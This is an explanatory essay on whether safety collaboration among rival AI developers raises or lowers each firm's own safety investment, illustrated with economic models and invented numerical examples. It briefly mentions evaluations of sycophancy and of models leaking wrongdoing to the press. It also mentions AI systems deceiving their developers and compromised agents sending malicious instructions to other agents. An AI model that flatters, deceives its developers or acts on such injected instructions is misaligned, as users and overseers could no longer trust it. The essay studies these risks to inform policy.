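# How safety collaboration among rival AI developers affects their own safety investment

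## What rival AI developers share, and what safety investment means

Safety collaboration among rival AI developers is joint work on the dangers of AI systems by companies that compete to build and sell them. Joint work by rivals on matters they agree not to compete over is usually called pre-competitive collaboration, and here those matters are safety research, testing and evaluation. Collaboration could lead each company to spend more or less on safety. Whether the systems are safer as a result is a separate question, because a company that spends less may still get more protection if enough of it comes from others.

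In June and early July 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. If they did this routinely, the head of testing at either company would soon face a budget question, since the rival's staff would find some of the faults that the company's own team would have found. The company could keep its team at full size and treat the rival's tests as an extra, or shrink the team until both companies' tests together found about as many faults as the old team did alone. The 2025 results give some support to both choices. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Anthropic's tests confirmed the robustness of its reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering), which OpenAI had already found internally. A company could stop paying for such duplicate work. But Anthropic also tried scenarios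 outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press. OpenAI had less work of its own to cut there, and a surprising result would have given its testers more to do.

### Forms of collaboration

The lightest form of collaboration is exchanging information about incidents and vulnerabilities. One company tells the others that an attack got past its safeguards, and each repairs its own system. American nuclear operators do something similar through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created and funded after the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how INPO evaluates plants and shares its findings within the industry.

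Testing each other's models goes further, because a competitor's staff examine the models, though their access can still be narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a further testing agreement in 2026, but it is unclear whether they concluded it. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Companies can also hire independent evaluators, as OpenAI has done with the four organisations listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Hiring evaluators raises a similar budget question, but it is not collaboration between rivals.

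Common benchmarks are standard tests that every participant runs. They spare each company the work of designing its own and make the scores comparable. Jointly funded research is a larger commitment. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggested several kinds of joint work, including formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), datasets for safety research, and countermeasures against the misuse of synthetic media.

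Under agreed minimum standards, companies promise to do at least a stated amount of safety work before they release a system. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an authority modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Its planned tasks include setting rules for reporting incidents, supporting outside testing before release and accrediting auditors, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

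In most of these arrangements, firms pool results, meaning that they share findings or tests but each still sets its own safety budget. In joint budgeting, the participants set their safety efforts together to maximise their combined payoff. Real arrangements can fall in between. A minimum standard sets a lower limit on each firm's effort without fixing the total, and a joint research fund sets the budget for only one project. The distinction matters because a firm that has just received a rival's findings for free will usually choose a different budget from the one the two firms would choose together.

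### Measuring a firm's own effort

A firm's own safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and pre-release time it spends on safety. All four measures are incomplete.

Measured safety spending depends on what a company counts as safety. OpenAI credited reasoning with improving both capability and safety, so the money spent training its reasoning models could be counted as either. Headcount doesn't capture automation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most labour-intensive part of Anthropic's assessment used a Claude-based agent to produce thousands of simulated conversations. A company that adopts such tools can do more testing with fewer testers. Measuring computing power would capture that change, but not how carefully people then read the transcripts. The number of days spent testing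 before release is probably the closest measure of what companies cut when they race, though a day of testing covers far more ground with automated tools than without them.

Some of what a developer gives up for safety never appears in its safety budget. Askell and colleagues include the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, the revenue a company gives up by not building a lucrative product, and lost performance, as when a manufacturer limits the speed of a self-driving car. The safety-performance tradeoff is the speed or capability that a developer gives up to make its system safer. A company can change it substantially without hiring or dismissing anyone.

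Cross-testing also makes safety investment harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers spent time on safety work that tested OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic got some benefit, since Bowman and colleagues say the exercise helped them hone their own tools. But a company could keep its total safety budget steady while spending less of it on its own systems.

### What reaches a firm from its rivals

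Effective safety is the protection a firm gets from its own effort plus whatever reaches it from others. The fraction of one firm's safety work that benefits another is the spillover rate, which runs from 0 to 1. A porch light that lights the owner's path fully and the neighbour's path half as well has a spillover rate of 0.5. For two firms, with efforts x₁ and x₂ and a spillover rate s, the simplest version is

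effective safety of firm 1 = x₁ + s·x₂

Suppose two identical firms each put 10 units of effort into safety and share nothing, so each has an effective safety of 10. They then begin to share at a spillover rate of 0.5, which means each firm gains half the benefit of the other's effort. If each cuts its own effort by a fifth, to 8 units, its effective safety still rises by a fifth, to 8 + 4 = 12. In general, when two identical firms start to share at a spillover rate of s, their effective safety falls only if each cuts its effort by a fraction greater than s/(1+s), which is a third when s is 0.5.

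The formula's weak point is that it counts a rival's work as a fraction of a firm's own, whether or not the two overlap. A second run of the same test on similar models adds little, but the sum understates the gain when each firm finds problems the other would have missed.

The remaining risk is a third quantity, the harm that can still happen. It depends on what the system can do, how many people use it, and what protections surround it. A developer that feels better protected may release a more powerful model sooner. This is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. An outsider, meaning a competing developer that is not part of the collaboration, may add risk that the participants' own tests do not cover. Even a careful test of a model does not fully measure risk. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their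 findings will not apply to ChatGPT, which can have instructions and filters that the versions they tested lacked.

### How firms respond to each other

Free riding is spending less because others' work already provides the benefit. A tenant who never salts the icy front steps, because the man downstairs always does, is free riding. This isn't necessarily bad, since the steps are no more slippery and salting them twice would waste salt. But if the man downstairs also leaves the salting to his neighbor, the steps stay icy.

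Efforts are strategic substitutes if a rival's increase leads a firm to cut its own. For example, when one flatmate buys a fire extinguisher for the kitchen, the other doesn't bother to buy one. Efforts are strategic complements if a rival's increase leads the firm to raise its own. Suppose two households share a yard with two gates, and each household is responsible for one. A lock on one gate is nearly useless while the other gate is open, so when the first household fits a lock, the second has more reason to fit one too.

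Shared safety findings could either reduce or increase a company's own safety investment. A finished fix that the company can copy may reduce its need to do the work itself. A report of a new kind of failure may instead lead it to invest more, because it raises the value of looking further.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how pooling and joint budgeting differ when efforts are substitutes. Suppose a unit of a firm's own effort costs 10, one more unit of protection is worth 20 minus the protection the firm already has, and half of each firm's work reaches the other once they share.

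| | Own effort, each firm | Effective safety, each firm | Net payoff, each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Pooling results | 6.7 | 10 | 83 |
| Joint budgeting | 8.9 | 13.3 | 89 |

A firm acting alone buys 10 units of safety, the point where another unit is worth exactly what it costs. Under pooling it still wants 10 units of protection, but a third of them come from its rival, so it pays for only 6.7. Both firms are as safe as before, and the whole gain from sharing is lower spending. Under joint budgeting the firms also count the benefit of each unit to the other, so each buys 8.9. That is still less than each buys without sharing, but effective safety is a third higher.

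Each firm has an incentive to break the joint budget, though. If one firm secretly cut its effort to 5.6 while the other kept its promise, the cheater's payoff would rise from 89 to about 94. The example also assumes that safety only protects against accidents and doesn't attract customers. Where it does attract them, part of each firm's spending only takes sales from the other, and a joint budget would tend to cut that part. In either case, the firms' combined payoff includes the public's losses from an accident only to the extent that the firms have to bear them.

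### The collective-action argument

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, focus on competition. Companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products because of customers, liability law and regulation, but they think these incentives are weaker for AI than in most industries. This is because customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, companies have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

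In a race where coming first is worth more than coming second, speed becomes more valuable, so a company moves resources towards whatever increases it. Safety work loses resources if it contributes less to speed than the alternatives do. The first company to cut safety work improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled this race to the bottom formally. It is a collective action problem because every company would prefer that none of them had cut. The drug industry also values speed but has no such general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

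To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. It doesn't mean ceasing to compete. Let p be the probability a company gives to its rival's cooperating. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is then rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

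Each of their five factors moves one term of this inequality. OpenAI's 2019 summary of the paper supplies most of the examples.

- High trust raises p. Companies can build it by being open about the resources they put into safety.
- Shared upside raises *a*, for instance when good early norms prevent accidents that would hurt everyone.
- Low exposure makes *b* less painful. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that went on using lead did little damage to those that complied.
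- Low advantage reduces *c*. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its connectors would fit few devices.
- Shared downside reduces *d*. A serious accident damages public trust in the whole industry, as nuclear operators learned at Three Mile Island.

If the payoffs *a* to *d* are 5, 0, 6 and 2, cooperation is never rational, however much a company trusts its rival. If a penalty lowers *c* from 6 to 4, a company will cooperate when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

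Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in anti-coordination games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Shared safety work can easily produce such a game. Suppose that a rival's testing protects a company almost as well as its own would, and that the company's payoff is 5 if both test, 3 if only it tests, 6 if only the rival tests and 1 if neither does. The company then does better by testing if the rival won't, and by not testing if the rival will. It tests only if it thinks the chance that the rival will test is below two in three, and leaves the testing to the rival if it thinks the chance is higher.

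Askell and colleagues recommend joint research because it yields useful safety solutions and makes clearer who is working on what. They do not ask whether a company that receives those solutions will free ride by trimming its own safety team, which leaves a gap in the case for pooled research. Their analysis is also deliberately pessimistic. They assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which they concede may not exist, and they treat cooperation as all or nothing, though companies can invest any amount. They offer the analysis as a way to think about the problem and do not measure what any company spent.

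### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can show whether a firm's effort rises or falls under stated assumptions, and which assumption reverses the result. They cannot provide the actual spillover rate between two AI developers. Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to share or not to share, so a difference in behaviour can be attributed to sharing, but the participants play for modest stakes and are not running companies.

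Field studies of other industries follow real firms and their budgets, but firms usually choose whether to join a programme, and those that join may already have differed from those that don't. A result from one industry may also depend on a regulator that another industry lacks. INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor INPO's work and impose meaningful sanctions.

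Competition cases provide evidence of what firms agreed among themselves, sometimes from their own internal documents. They are a poor guide to the average collaboration because authorities pursue collaborations that look suspicious.

The record of AI developers covers the right companies, but it is short, and the companies choose most of what they publish. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. For example, Anthropic tested OpenAI's older models and found problems with sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user) and with resistance to misuse. Weeks later, in early August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and reported substantial improvements in both areas. But OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched research priorities it already had, so it might well have made the same improvements, at the same cost, without them.

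## Models of shared safety information: when firms free-ride

A published safety finding is close to what economists call a public good. Any number of companies can use it without using it up, and the company that paid for it cannot easily stop others from using it. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods because each pays the full cost of its work but gets only part of the benefit. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers do too little safety research because the upfront costs are high and much of the value spills over to others.

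"Too little" here means less than would be best for everyone together. Firms that spend too little in this sense don't necessarily spend less than they would without sharing, and sharing doesn't necessarily make them less safe. The simplest model for testing either effect leaves out competition for customers, so one firm's safety work never reduces another's sales.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers rather than figures from the papers below, two firms would each lose 100 in an accident. Each firm's chance of an accident is 1/(1 + z), where z is its effective safety at a spillover rate of s. A unit of effort costs 1.

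One more unit of safety reduces a firm's expected loss by about 100/(1 + z)². The firm keeps investing until that reduction equals the unit's cost of 1, which happens at z = 9. It doesn't matter to the firm who supplies the 9 units. Without sharing (s = 0), it has to supply all of them itself, but with full sharing (s = 1), the two firms' efforts only need to add up to 9. Under a joint budget, the firms count each unit's benefit to both of them, so they invest until 200/(1 + z)² equals 1.

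| | Own effort, each firm | Effective safety | Chance of an accident | Effort plus expected loss, each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 9 | 9 | 10% | 19 |
| Pooling results, s = 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 10% | 14.5 |
| Joint budgeting, s = 1 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 7.1% | 13.6 |

Pooling again leaves each firm as safe as before, this time with half the effort. Any split of spending that adds up to 9 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its spending alone. This includes the even split, but also one where the first firm spends 9 and the second spends nothing.

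With more firms, a firm's own spending is an even worse guide to its safety. If five firms share fully and divide the work evenly, each spends 1.8, or 80% less than before. An observer who saw these cuts would probably conclude that the firms had become reckless, though each would be exactly as safe as before. The firms could still do better with a joint budget, under which each would spend 4.3 and effective safety would rise to 21.4.

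### Firms that share security information

In the early 2000s the American government encouraged companies to tell each other about security breaches through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Economists then asked how this would affect the companies' own security budgets.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each spend money on security, share a given fraction of what they learn, and lose a fixed sum if an attacker gets in. The loss is the same whether or not the other firm also suffers a breach, so the model excludes rivalry. In the simplest case, a firm's protection depends on its own spending plus the shared fraction of its partner's, as in the example above. Each firm then cuts its own spending by one dollar for every dollar's worth of protection it gets from its partner. Both firms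 spend less than they would without sharing, and the probability of a breach stays the same.

This exact offset depends on adding the two efforts together. Suppose instead that an attack has to get past two separate layers, one from the firm's own work and one from its partner's. The probabilities then multiply, as in another of their cases:

P = 1 / ((1 + own spending) × (1 + spending shared by the partner))

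If the loss is 100 and the firms share everything, each cuts its spending from 9 to about 3.6, a deeper cut than in the worked example, but the chance of a breach still falls from 10% to 4.6%. Cross-testing of AI models resembles this case to the extent that each company's testers examine areas the other's testers don't.

Sharing can also leave a firm less safe. Gordon and colleagues give a case in which each further dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. When the partner's information halves the risk, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the dollars it cut were its most effective ones. Spending on a filter against misuse might also become more effective with each dollar if attackers can easily get around the filter until its makers close the last few gaps.

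In general, whether sharing makes a firm safer depends on the value of one more dollar of spending at the level where, with its partner's help, the firm would be exactly as safe as before. If that dollar is worth more than the last dollar was worth before sharing, the firm keeps spending and ends up safer. If it is worth less, the firm stops before reaching that level and ends up less safe.

Sharing makes the firm better off in all these cases, because it could always keep its old budget and enjoy the extra protection. But if an accident at an AI company mainly hurts other people, those people face a slightly higher risk in the third case and get none of the savings.

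With separate budgets, each firm ignores how its spending benefits its partner, so a small increase by either would lower their combined costs. Minimizing those costs can still require one firm to spend less. In a numerical example with unequal firms, the first spends 10 and the second 8 when they don't share. Once they share, the first spends just under 7 and the second just over 6. Their combined costs are lowest when the first spends 6.41 and the second 8.45. The second firm shares a larger fraction of its work, so it should spend more than it did before any sharing, while the first should cut further.

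A more basic problem is that firms may not share at all. Gordon and colleagues find that if each firm can choose how much to share, it shares nothing, because the more it shares, the more its partner cuts back and the less it gets in return. They propose charging each member for the other members' actual losses and giving it a fixed rebate, so that it has reason to treat a partner's breach as its own. They had little evidence on how firms behave in practice, but cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than one in ten respondents said they notified a sharing centre after an incident.

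Gordon and colleagues assume throughout that a partner's information never makes a firm's own next dollar of safety spending more useful. They note that the firm would spend more if it did, but call that case unrealistic. Their assumption fits better when the partner shares a finished fix than when it reports a new kind of failure.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, get nearly the opposite result. When one firm invests more in security or shares more information, the other responds by doing more of both, so sharing and investment are strategic complements. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to customers. In their model, firms choose how much to invest and share, then set prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm if its competitor is helping it prevent breaches, so shared information raises demand. This lets the firms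 charge more and weakens price competition between them, both of which make further security investment more worthwhile.

Gordon and colleagues also measure investment in dollars, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose measure it as a level. According to one of Gal-Or and Ghose's footnotes, that level can represent the overall security a firm attains, which shared information makes cheaper to reach. Under that interpretation, the firms in their model become safer but don't necessarily spend more.

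Complementarity also has limits. If sharing put customers off, the firms in the model would share nothing. If a rival's investment drew away too many of a firm's customers, the firm might not respond by investing more. Free riding can return when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per customer and lets it cut its prices. Some AI safeguards, such as filters that screen every conversation, have costs of this kind.

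The better model for an AI company depends on what its customers can see. Corporate buyers ask about data leaks, so pooling work on leaks might well attract customers. They can't easily tell whether an AI system would deceive its developers in some rare situation, so the free-riding model probably fits research on deception better. Neither paper tests its model against firms' actual budgets.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

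In the worked example, safety depends on the sum of the firms' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules: weakest-link, where everyone gets the protection of whoever does least, and best-shot, where everyone gets the protection of whoever does most. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the combined work of its builders (sum) or on its lowest point (weakest-link). If there are several walls, only the highest matters (best-shot).

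The numbers from the worked example, with each firm again losing 100 in an accident, give quite different results under the three rules.

| Safety depends on | Effort with separate budgets | Safety | Effort with a joint budget | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 4.5 each | 9 | 6.6 each | 13.1 |
| The weakest firm | Any equal amount from 0 to 9 | The same amount | 9 each | 9 |
| The best firm | One spends 9, the other 0 | 9 | One spends 13.1, the other 0 | 13.1 |

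Searching for faults in AI models roughly fits the **sum** model, in which each firm's effort adds to the total, provided the testers don't keep finding the same faults. The firms in the table are identical, but real companies differ. Varian shows that the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs then does all the work and the others free ride. This may be the wrong firm, since the company most worried about accidents isn't always the one that can test most cheaply. If the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs can commit to its budget first, it may choose to do nothing and leave the work to a firm that cares less and will do less of it.

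A better method for making models reliable is a best-shot good if everyone can adopt it, since nobody needs the second-best method. If the firms shared a budget, they would still have one firm do all the work, so a company that closes its own programme and adopts a rival's superior method may be doing what a good plan would require. But the firm left doing the work does too little of it. Hirshleifer finds that this shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule than when the firms' efforts add up. Varian finds no difference, because in his model each unit of effort costs a firm the same however much it does, so a single firm does everything in both cases. The best-shot rule fits research less well when nobody knows which approach will succeed, because a second team then adds another chance of success.

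**The weakest link.** Someone who wants an AI system's help to build a weapon can try every model and use the one with the poorest safeguards, so the public is only as safe as the weakest developer makes it. Firms don't free-ride in this case, because a firm that cuts its effort below the others' immediately lowers its own protection. But no firm gains by doing more than the weakest, so they can get stuck at any common level of effort, including zero.

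When safety depends on the firm that makes the least effort, pooling can raise each firm's own effort. Suppose that one of two firms has an inexperienced safety team, and each unit of effort costs it 4 instead of 1. It stops at 4 units, and the other firm has no reason to go further. If shared tools bring the weaker firm's cost down to 1, both can rise to 9 units. The stronger firm's spending rises from 4 to 9, the weaker firm's falls from 16 to 9, and safety more than doubles. This doesn't work if the weakest link is a firm outside the sharing arrangement. The participants' effort then does nothing to stop the kind of misuse that the outsider allows, though it may still prevent other harms.

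Varian finds that when firms' costs vary, adding firms makes a system more reliable under the sum rule, because the group is more likely to include a firm with low costs, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the group is also more likely to include one that invests little.

He also finds that the two rules require different liability laws. Under the sum rule, making the firm with the lowest costs pay for everyone's losses is enough to produce the right total effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only the firms that fall below it. With such a standard, each firm also knows what to expect of the others, which helps them settle on the best of the many possible levels of effort. Agreed minimum standards among AI developers could help in the same way, if each developer believed the others would comply.

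Real cases often fall between these rules. Cornes (2007) considers "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest contribution counts most but the others also count, and finds that they have a single equilibrium. Firms therefore risk getting stuck at zero under the strict rule, but may not when safety depends mostly, rather than entirely, on the weakest firm. Experiments offer some support for the predicted ranking of the rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

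### Protection that a careless partner can undo

In the weakest-link case, any effort a firm makes beyond that of the least careful firm is wasted. The problem is milder when a firm's precautions prevent its own accidents but not those that spread from other firms. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this with two airlines deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. Screening catches bombs in bags that an airline checks in itself, but not in bags transferred from the other airline.

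In their example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb among its own bags and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. These probabilities are far above any real risk, to keep the arithmetic simple. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs. The saving is smaller because screening is useless on a flight that a transferred bomb would have destroyed anyway.

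The result is two equilibria. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. Efforts are complements, so an airline screens if the other does and stops if the other stops. If screening cost 250, neither airline would screen whatever the other did, although both would be better off if they both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting the other airline to screen isn't enough to make an airline screen.

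Firms have even less incentive to invest in safety where one failure can spread to everybody. A bomb can explode only once, but a virus can infect every computer on a network. If ten airlines face the same figures and nine don't screen, the tenth will still pay up to about 181 for screening. With the same probabilities, the owner of one computer on a network of ten would pay only up to about 77 for protection if the other nine were unprotected. As the network grows, that amount approaches zero.

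AI agents that exchange instructions with other companies' agents could create a similar risk. A developer can test its own agent thoroughly and still be harmed when another company's compromised agent sends it malicious instructions. If developers can't screen incoming instructions, each has more reason to secure its own agents when it knows the others have secured theirs. Collaboration could then raise every company's safety effort just by assuring each one that the others are securing their agents.

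But the same kind of interdependence can produce free riding. In Kunreuther and Heal's vaccination example, a person has less reason to get vaccinated if everybody else already is, because nobody is left to infect them. An airline, by contrast, still faces danger from its own bags however careful its partners are. A developer is more like the airline if its accidents mostly start with its own models.

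An industry association can help firms reach the better equilibrium. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen. AI developers could similarly refuse connections from agents that haven't passed agreed tests. Not every firm has to join at the start. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) identifies the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest, and shows that starting with this group is the cheapest way to bring about the change.

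### When one accident damages the whole industry

One developer may also harm the others by damaging the industry's reputation, which is the shared downside that Askell and colleagues list. Trout calls this the danger of an "AI Three Mile Island". After such a disaster, governments might restrict careful developers along with careless ones.

In this case, harm spills over between firms, which can reverse the effect of a joint budget on each firm's own effort. In the example of the two invented firms, an accident at either one would now cost each of them 100.

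| | Own effort, each firm | Effective safety |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 9 | 9 |
| No sharing, joint budget | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Pooling results, s = 1, separate budgets | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Pooling results, s = 1, joint budget | 9.5 | 19 |

Without collaboration, each firm still spends 9 because it ignores the damage its accidents do to the other. Under a joint budget, the firms take that damage into account, and each raises its effort to 13.1. If they pool results instead, each firm's own effort falls to 6.6, but safety rises as much as under a joint budget because each firm now has a reason to prevent the other's accidents as well as its own. Each firm also has a reason to give its findings away, which the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model lacked. It has the same reason to give them to outsiders, whose accidents would harm it as much as the other participant's.

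In these figures, each accident does separate damage. If public trust can only collapse once, a firm gains less from being careful the more likely its rival is to cause the collapse anyway. The firms' safety efforts are then complements, as with the airlines, and a developer that thinks a disaster elsewhere is inevitable has less reason to be careful.

The argument also depends on one firm's accident hurting its rivals. A scandal at one company may instead send its customers to the others. Gordon and colleagues point out that a firm profiting from a rival's breaches has a reason to withhold information that would prevent them. In AI, small failures traceable to one product probably help competitors, while a catastrophe would probably hurt all developers.

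Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophic risks. Kunreuther and Heal had made a related point about airlines. An insurer that covers only one airline has little reason to care about bombs that reach the other, but one that covers both can require both to screen for them. A common insurer for AI developers would have the same incentive to consider how each developer's safety work benefits the others, though only for the losses its policies cover.

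## Models of joint research between firms that compete for customers

A company that shares a safety finding with a rival may lose customers to it if the finding makes the rival's product cheaper to run or easier to sell. The company's own research spending then strengthens its competitor. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for research that lowers production costs. Their results also apply to safety work that lowers the cost of accidents.

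The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. They had in mind programmes such as ESPRIT, a European scheme in which information technology companies shared basic research but stayed rivals in the market. In the model, such companies don't necessarily do less research, even though they stop duplicating each other's work, or sell less, even though they have more market power.

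### From research budgets to sales

Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, then how much to sell. Suppose nobody would pay more than 20 for a unit, and the price falls by 1 for every unit the firms sell between them. Before any research, a unit costs 10 to supply, including the expected cost of the accidents it causes. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by s, the spillover rate. Doing x units of research costs x² (a research-cost parameter of 2 in the model's notation), so each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

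The model is easiest to solve backwards. Once both firms have done their research, firm 1 chooses its sales, q₁, to maximise its margin times its sales:

(10 + x₁ + s·x₂ − q₁ − q₂) · q₁

Its best choice is (10 + x₁ + s·x₂ − q₂)/2. Firm 2 reasons in the same way, and solving the two conditions together gives

q₁ = [10 + (2 − s)·x₁ + (2s − 1)·x₂] / 3

Firm 1 then earns q₁² before paying for its research.

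The term (2s − 1) determines the main result. Each unit of a rival's research lowers firm 1's cost by s, which counts twice in the formula, but it also lowers the rival's own cost by 1, which makes the rival a stronger competitor. On balance, the rival's research reduces firm 1's sales if s is less than one half and increases them if s is more than one half.

With separate budgets, firm 1 maximises q₁² − x₁², so it does research up to x₁ = q₁(2 − s)/3. With a joint budget, the firms also count what each one's research does to the other's sales. This adds (2s − 1) to (2 − s), and each firm does research up to x = q(1 + s)/3. Two equal firms each sell [10 + (1 + s)x]/3, which gives

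separate budgets: x = 10(2 − s) / [9 − (2 − s)(1 + s)]

joint budget: x = 10(1 + s) / [9 − (1 + s)²]

At a spillover rate s of 0.2, research comes to 18/6.84 = 2.63 when the firms set their budgets separately and 12/7.56 = 1.59 when they set them jointly. A joint budget produces more research only if 1 + s is greater than 2 − s, that is, if s exceeds one half.

| Spillover rate | Own research, separate budgets | Own research, joint budget | Total cost reduction, separate budgets | Total cost reduction, joint budget |
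|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 |

The total cost reduction is a firm's own research plus what reaches it from its rival, so it corresponds to effective safety.

Firms that set their research budgets jointly consider both how their research benefits the rival and how many customers it takes from the rival. When the spillover rate is low, much of a firm's reward for research comes from taking those customers. This brings the two firms no combined gain, so they cut research that does nothing else. When the rate is high, the benefit to the rival is larger, so they do more research.

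A joint budget raises each firm's profit in both cases. At a rate of 0.2, profit rises from 12.3 to 13.2 while effective safety falls by 40%. At 0.8, profit rises from 16.2 to 17.4 and effective safety rises by 78%. So if two developers want to plan their safety research together, that is not evidence of whether safety would rise or fall.

Firms are also tempted to cheat in opposite directions at high and low rates. At a rate of 0.8, a firm that secretly broke the joint budget would cut its research from 3.13 to 1.89. At 0.2, it would raise its research from 1.59 to 2.83, because it could win customers while its partner held back. A safety agreement at the lower rate would therefore have to stop firms from doing more safety work than they agreed to.

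In the columns for separate budgets, the firms only pool results. When the spillover rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, each firm cuts its own research by a third and effective safety stays at 3.16. At full sharing, effective safety falls to 2.86. Each firm does less research because more of the benefit goes to its competitor. This isn't free riding in the strict sense, because in this model a rival's findings don't make a firm's own additional research any less useful. When the spillover rate is above one half, the firms' efforts are complements, since a rival's research increases a firm's sales and the firm's own research then saves money on more units sold.

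D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also consider firms that agree on both research and sales. At a spillover rate of 0.8, these firms do even more research, 3.78 each, because they keep more of what it earns. But they sell only 8.4 units between them, compared with 10.4 under a joint research budget and 8.8 with no cooperation. At spillover rates up to 0.4, firms that don't cooperate come closest to the amount of research that is best for firms and customers combined. At 0.2, that amount is 4.69, well above what the firms do under any of the three arrangements. The original article ranked firms that agree on both research and sales as closest at low spillover rates because of a reversed inequality, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum.

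### Sharing results and setting budgets together

In the models described so far, the spillover rate is the same whether or not the firms set their research budgets together, but in practice collaboration usually raises it. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) treats sharing results and coordinating budgets as separate choices, so firms can do either, both or neither.

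In one model, firms that share all their research but set their budgets separately improve their technology less and charge higher prices than firms that do research independently. Firms that also set their budgets together produce the highest combined benefit for customers and firms when they compete by choosing how much to sell, and in most cases when they compete on price.

In their model, a rival's spending spills over rather than its results. Each firm's cost reduction depends on its own spending plus a fraction of its rival's, with diminishing returns. The table uses the same demand and initial cost as before and assumes that the cost reduction is the square root of this combined spending.

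| | Own spending, each firm | Cost reduction | Price | Profit, each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover rate 0.2, separate budgets | 5.2 | 2.50 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 0.8 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Full sharing, joint budget | 4.1 | 2.86 | 11.4 | 14.3 |

When firms only pool their results, each cuts its spending by 85% and effective safety halves, but profits rise. In the models without rivalry, pooling often left firms exactly as safe as before. With rivalry, firms have two reasons to spend less: each needs less of its own research when it has its rival's, and whatever it does find helps its rival equally.

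Adding a joint budget reverses the fall in safety and leaves each firm safer than it was when little of its rival's research reached it, though each still spends about a fifth less than it did then. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, summarise the earlier result that full sharing with a joint budget gives lower prices and higher profits than sharing alone, coordination alone or no cooperation. They then ask whether a single industry-wide venture is the best arrangement.

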